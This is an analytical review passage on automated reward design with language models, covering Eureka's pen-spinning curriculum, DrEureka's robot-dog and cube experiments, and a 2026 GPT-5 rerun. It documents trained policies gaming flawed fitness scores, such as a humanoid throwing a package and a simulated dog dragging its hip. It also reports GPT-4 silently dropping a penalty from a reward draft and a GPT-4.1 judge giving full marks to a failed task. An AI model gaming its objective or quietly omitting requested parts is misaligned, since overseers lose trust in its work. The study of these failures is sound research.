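Ma and colleagues used a curriculum, meaning they trained on an easier task first. They took the standard task of turning a cube, replaced the cube with a pen, and had Eureka write a reward for turning the pen to random orientations. They trained a policy with this reward, then continued training it with the same reward on a fixed sequence of target orientations that together make up a spin. When the pen reached one target, the simulator set the next, and it returned to the first target after the last.

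The resulting policy spun the pen for many consecutive cycles. Neither a policy with only the first stage of training nor one trained on the spin from the beginning could complete a single cycle. People designed both stages and chose the sequence of targets, so the result came from both their curriculum and GPT-4's reward. The paper describes pen spinning as infeasible with manual reward engineering, but all three policies used Eureka's reward. Testing that claim would require training a policy with a human-written reward and the same curriculum.

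### Was the comparison with human experts fair?

Eureka had a large advantage because it searched for rewards that scored well on F and was then graded on F. To guard against lucky training runs, Ma and colleagues retrained each final reward five times, took the best of 10 checkpoints from each run, and averaged the results. They did the same for the human rewards. But retraining cannot correct for flaws in F. A human designer may also have cared about things F doesn't measure, such as smooth movement, and would get no credit for them.

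F is crude in some of these tasks. In one, the hands have to pour water from a kettle into a bucket, but F counts a success whenever the spout is within 0.05 units of the bucket, whether or not any water comes out. Eureka's revision of the human reward for this task raised the success rate from 11% to 91%, which is a large improvement in bringing the kettle to the bucket but not necessarily in pouring. In one of the door tasks, F and the description appear to conflict. The official text, which GPT-4 received, describes the task as closing an open door, while F seems to require the door's two handles to be far apart, as they are when it is open. A search guided by F should produce a policy that opens the door, regardless of the text.

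The amount of effort also differed. Eureka could try 400 rewards per task, but nobody recorded how many the human designers tried or whether they were aiming for the highest possible F. Some designers probably stopped once the robot did the task acceptably.

The training settings, however, favored the human rewards. The benchmarks' designers had tuned the learning algorithm for each task to work well with their own reward, and Ma and colleagues left those settings unchanged. This could matter a lot, because the ranking of rewards depended strongly on training conditions in Booth and colleagues' toy world. Eureka could partly compensate, since it tested every candidate under the same settings and kept the ones that worked well with them. Tuning the settings for Eureka's rewards might have raised its scores further.

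The results are solid evidence that an automatic search could find rewards with higher fitness than the rewards supplied with these benchmarks, often by a wide margin. They are much weaker evidence that GPT-4 designs rewards better than an expert does. Testing that would require giving the experts the same fitness function F and 400 training runs, and tuning the settings separately for each side.

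## High scores without the wanted behavior: DrEureka and a 2026 test of Eureka

Eureka keeps whichever reward leads to the highest F, so anything people want but F doesn't measure has no effect on the choice. One example is water coming out of the kettle. Another is how a humanoid runs, if F measures only its speed.

### Written comments instead of F

Ma and colleagues acknowledged this problem and tried a version of Eureka that doesn't use F. GPT-4 wrote one reward at a time for a simulated humanoid meant to run as fast as possible. After each training run, a person watched the result and typed a comment, which GPT-4 used instead of the automatic summary of training statistics to revise the reward.

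The first reward was for forward speed, and the humanoid learned to travel in squat jumps. When the person asked for running, GPT-4 added a bonus for alternating legs and a penalty for having both feet off the ground, and the humanoid waddled like a duck, with its torso very low. GPT-4 then penalized a low torso, and the humanoid hopped on one foot. In the next draft, GPT-4 left out the low-torso penalty without mentioning it. The person noticed and asked GPT-4 to restore it.

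Two mistakes in the code may have prolonged this exchange. The jumping penalty adds up the airborne feet of all the robots training in parallel and subtracts that total from each robot's reward, so a robot that jumps loses no more than one that keeps a foot down. The bonus for alternating legs goes to any robot whose two joint readings differ at that moment, so a robot can earn it by holding one leg forward. Both mistakes remained in the last draft, but the comments still corrected the behavior because GPT-4 kept adding terms that worked around the mistakes.

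Ma and colleagues then showed 20 people two videos, one of this humanoid and one of the humanoid from ordinary Eureka. Fifteen preferred the one trained with comments, although it was 26% slower (a speed of 5.58, against 7.53). If the viewers had chosen at random, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 4% of the time. They all compared the same two policies, so the result is weak evidence of how reliably comments improve a gait. But it does show that F can rank policies differently from people, since selecting by F would have rejected the humanoid that most viewers preferred.

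People can also help at the start of a search. On several of the two-handed tasks, Ma and colleagues gave Eureka the human-written reward as its first draft. The final rewards beat both the human originals and the ones Eureka wrote from scratch. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which quantities matter for a task but are less good at combining them into a reward. Eureka still used F to choose the best rewards in that experiment, so the result doesn't address what F leaves out.

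### DrEureka: from the simulator to a real robot

With a real robot, F can also be wrong because the search can measure only the robot's performance in the simulator, not in the real world, where it matters.

In the main DrEureka experiment, a Unitree Go1 robot dog had to run forward at 2 meters per second. If v is its forward speed, the fitness score for each step was

exp(−(v − 2)²/0.25),

which is 1 at exactly 2 m/s and about 0.02 at 1 m/s. The formula doesn't mention posture or how hard the motors work. A policy can therefore raise its score by driving the simulated motors harder than real ones could safely run. A reward that penalizes this may produce a slightly slower robot, in which case it loses to a reward without the penalty. Ma and colleagues give this as the reason that Eureka's search tends to favor rewards without safety terms.

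DrEureka left F unchanged and added a safety instruction to GPT-4's prompt. The instruction specified that the policy would run on a real robot, and it called for a torso height near 0.34 meters, a level body, smooth leg movements and joints that stay within their limits. Adding safety terms to the finished reward by hand was another option, but a penalty that is too large can make a robot overly cautious.

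Without the instruction, Eureka's final reward was

exp(−(v − 2)²/2) − 0.25 × (change in action) − 0.25 × (rotation speed).

With the instruction, it was

exp(−|v − 2|) × exp(−5|h − 0.34|) × exp(−5 × tilt) × L × exp(−0.1 × change in action),

where h is the height of the torso and L is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise. The second reward has more safety terms, and it also multiplies its parts instead of adding them. In a sum, a robot can make up for bad posture by running at the right speed. In a product, it can't. A robot that runs at exactly 2 m/s with its torso 20 centimeters too low gets about 37% of the full reward, and a robot with a joint past its limit gets nothing.

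To isolate the effect of the safety instruction, Ma and colleagues trained policies with each reward in the ordinary simulator, without varying its physics. Policies trained with the reward written without safety instructions were faster in simulation, at 1.83 m/s against 1.70, but on the real robot their speed was 0.0 m/s, against 1.21 for those trained with the safety-prompted reward. Without the safety instruction, the simulated robot had learned to drag its hip and three of its feet along the ground, and the real one fell on its face at the starting line.

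A search that compared these two rewards by F would have picked the one that fails. The experiment included only one reward of each kind, so it can't show how often plain Eureka would fail this way. But a person watching the simulation could have seen the dragging hip before anyone switched on the robot.

The paper describes DrEureka as working "without human intervention." This is true of the search, but people supplied much of what F was missing, including the correct torso height. In another task, the robot dog had to balance on a yoga ball, and F counted the steps it stayed on. The prompt for that task also gave GPT-4 an approximate coefficient for any penalty on motor torque. In the lab, the real robot stayed on the ball for an average of 15.4 seconds, on a leash that kept it in place but did not hold it up.

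### Varying the physics

The other half of DrEureka is domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physics during training so that the policy doesn't depend on one exact value of a quantity such as friction. Engineers usually choose the ranges by hand. DrEureka first tests the policy from the reward search while changing one physical quantity at a time, and records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still works. GPT-4 then picks narrower ranges within those limits. For friction, the limits were 0 and 10, and in one example GPT-4 chose 0.5 to 5 to cover surfaces such as tiles, grass and dirt. GPT-4 wrote 16 sets of ranges, and Ma and colleagues trained policies on each.

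The limits were essential. When GPT-4 chose ranges without them, 15 of the 16 policies moved in a jerky and dangerous way, often tripping the robot's power cutoff, and the average speed was 0.09 m/s. The main results on the real robot were as follows:

| Reward | Physics during training | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Eureka | Fixed | 0.0 |
| Safety-prompted | Fixed | 1.21 |
| Human-written | Human-chosen ranges | 1.32 |
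| Safety-prompted | Human-chosen ranges | 1.35 |
| Safety-prompted | GPT-4's ranges, average of 16 | 1.66 |
| Safety-prompted | GPT-4's ranges, best of 16 | 1.83 |

With the same human-chosen ranges, GPT-4's reward and the human-written one did about equally well, so most of DrEureka's lead came from the physics ranges. The average of 1.66 is a fairer figure than the best of 1.83, because Ma and colleagues could not tell in simulation which of the 16 would do best and had to try them all on the robot.

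In a third task, a robot hand had to turn a cube. The simulator sometimes registers extreme spinning speeds that aren't real, so Ma and colleagues restricted F itself, capping the speed it counts at 0.25 radians per second. They write that the policy gets no explicit reward for turning the cube faster, but the printed code gives it 0.25 points per step at the cap and 0.88 at five times that speed. In 20 seconds on the real hand, the DrEureka policies turned the cube 4.67 radians on average, against 3.24 for the human design. They also dropped it more, holding it for 16.3 seconds on average, while the human design held it for the full 20. The best of the 16 DrEureka policies turned it 9.39 radians without dropping it.

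### The thrown package

A better language model may not write rewards that follow the whole instruction when F checks only part of it. Lee and colleagues provide some evidence of this from rerunning Eureka with GPT-5, a much stronger model than the GPT-4 of 2023.

In one task, a simulated humanoid had to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a goal. The benchmark counts a success when the package ends up close enough to the goal, however it got there. Eureka's policies succeeded 95% of the time, but the humanoid threw the package. GPT-5 had the full instruction in its prompt, but the feedback from training consisted of the success rate and reward statistics, neither of which distinguishes a throw from a push.

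Lee and colleagues' own method, Reward Design Agent, has GPT-5 judge the robot's behavior from images. GPT-5 first splits the instruction into subtasks and writes rewards with a part for each. After training, it reviews three attempts by each policy and scores every subtask as failed, partly done or done. The method keeps the reward with the highest average score in each round, so this score replaces F. GPT-5 also describes what went wrong and uses the description to revise the subtasks and the reward.

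In the package task, an early policy reached the goal by leaning its torso against the package. GPT-5 identified the weak hand contact and multiplied the reward for forward motion by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. Pushing then earned very little unless both hands were in place.

To measure how well a policy followed the instruction, Lee and colleagues had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rate videos of it from 1 to 5. They call the result, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the alignment rate. The results for the four humanoid tasks were:

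| Task | Eureka: success | Eureka: alignment | New method: success | New method: alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Deliver a package | 0.95 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Go through a door | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Basketball | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

The basketball result is a reason to doubt GPT-4.1's ratings. The new method's humanoid never scored a basket, yet GPT-4.1 gave it a perfect rating, which it was instructed to give only to videos in which the robot achieves every goal. Lee and colleagues report that the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from learning to throw it. Without basketball, the new method's average alignment is 0.60 and Eureka's is 0.46, so the gap shrinks from 0.23 to 0.14.

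The comparison also favors the new method, much as grading on F favored Eureka in 2023. Reward Design Agent searches for behavior that looks right to GPT-5, and a similar model, GPT-4.1, then grades it. Lee and colleagues chose a different model for grading to reduce this bias, but the two may well miss the same flaws, and the paper reports no ratings by people. Lee and colleagues also say they divide the ratings by 5, which can't give a result below 0.2, but some of the published rates are 0.04 or 0.

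The package example still holds, since the paper's images show that the humanoid didn't push the package as instructed. It is less clear how common such cases are. On 12 simpler tabletop tasks, Eureka averaged 0.87 on both success and alignment. The clearest exception was standing a peg upright, where it always succeeded but had an alignment rate of only 0.46. A mismatch was also more likely on the humanoid tasks because the benchmark had no written instructions for them. Lee and colleagues wrote their own, and the package instruction included requirements, such as maintaining contact, that the success check doesn't test.

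### Does automation reduce misspecification or move it?

These results support two quite different views of automated reward design.

On the optimistic view, automation makes objectives explicit and easy to correct. Engineers already design rewards by trial and error, and they often leave their real standards unwritten. Eureka requires someone to write F down, and it produces rewards that people can read. When a robot misbehaves, a person can often fix the problem with a sentence of plain English instead of working out the formula. After four short comments, one of which restored a penalty that had disappeared from the code, the humanoid learned a gait that most viewers preferred. Adding a few lines about safety produced a robot dog that ran at 1.21 m/s instead of falling over. The thrown package looks like the same kind of problem, since anyone who watched the video could have objected.

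*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), by a separate group, also supports this view. (The first author is Michel Ma, not Yecheng Jason Ma.) Language models wrote rewards for a racing game from text instructions. Feedback from people and a model that compares images of the results guided the search. The resulting drivers were competitive with GT Sophy, a champion-level racing agent. This shows that automated design can work in a complex setting when people and visual checks help guide the search. The paper does not test how often a search guided by a fixed F goes wrong.

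On the pessimistic view, automation moves the problem from R to F and makes it worse. A reward that teaches throwing is as good as one that teaches pushing, judged by F alone, if both deliver the package. An engineer watching the robot would reject the throw even without a written rule against it, and most of the practitioners surveyed by Booth and colleagues relied on watching. Eureka can try hundreds of rewards with nobody watching, which removes this informal check and gives the search many more chances to find a gap in F. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) calls Eureka's inability to define good performance for itself a serious limitation.

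The robot dog is the best evidence for the pessimistic view, because the reward that produced the higher speed in simulation was the one that failed in reality. The successful corrections also fit this view, since they worked because someone had noticed what F missed and described it. Having a model watch the videos doesn't remove the difficulty, because its score is just another F. GPT-4.1 gave full marks to a humanoid that never scored a basket, and in experiments by Luo and colleagues, training with a learned visual reward taught robots to open the wrong drawer.

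It is harder to say whether automated reward design leads to worse misspecification than writing rewards by hand. On the four humanoid tasks, the benchmark's own rewards had an alignment rate of 0.16, far below Eureka's 0.47. But their success rate was only 0.05, and a robot that fails at its task gets a low rating however well it otherwise behaves. The low alignment rate therefore doesn't show that hand-written rewards lead to more reward hacking.

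None of these studies has directly tested whether a longer search finds more of F's gaps. Such a test would need to use an F with a known flaw and count how often the unwanted behavior appears as the number of candidate rewards grows. VIP's planner test came close, and in it more search often hurt the weaker visual rewards. But with Reward Design Agent, going from one candidate per round to eight raised the alignment rate from 0.46 to 0.84 on two tasks. More search seems to help when the score captures most of what people want, although the judge in the Reward Design Agent test was again a model similar to the one guiding the search.

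Preventing unwanted behavior depends largely on whether people can spot it in time. A dragging hip or a flying package is obvious on video and easy to describe. Strain on a motor is much harder to see, and people can warn against it in the prompt only if they think of it beforehand.
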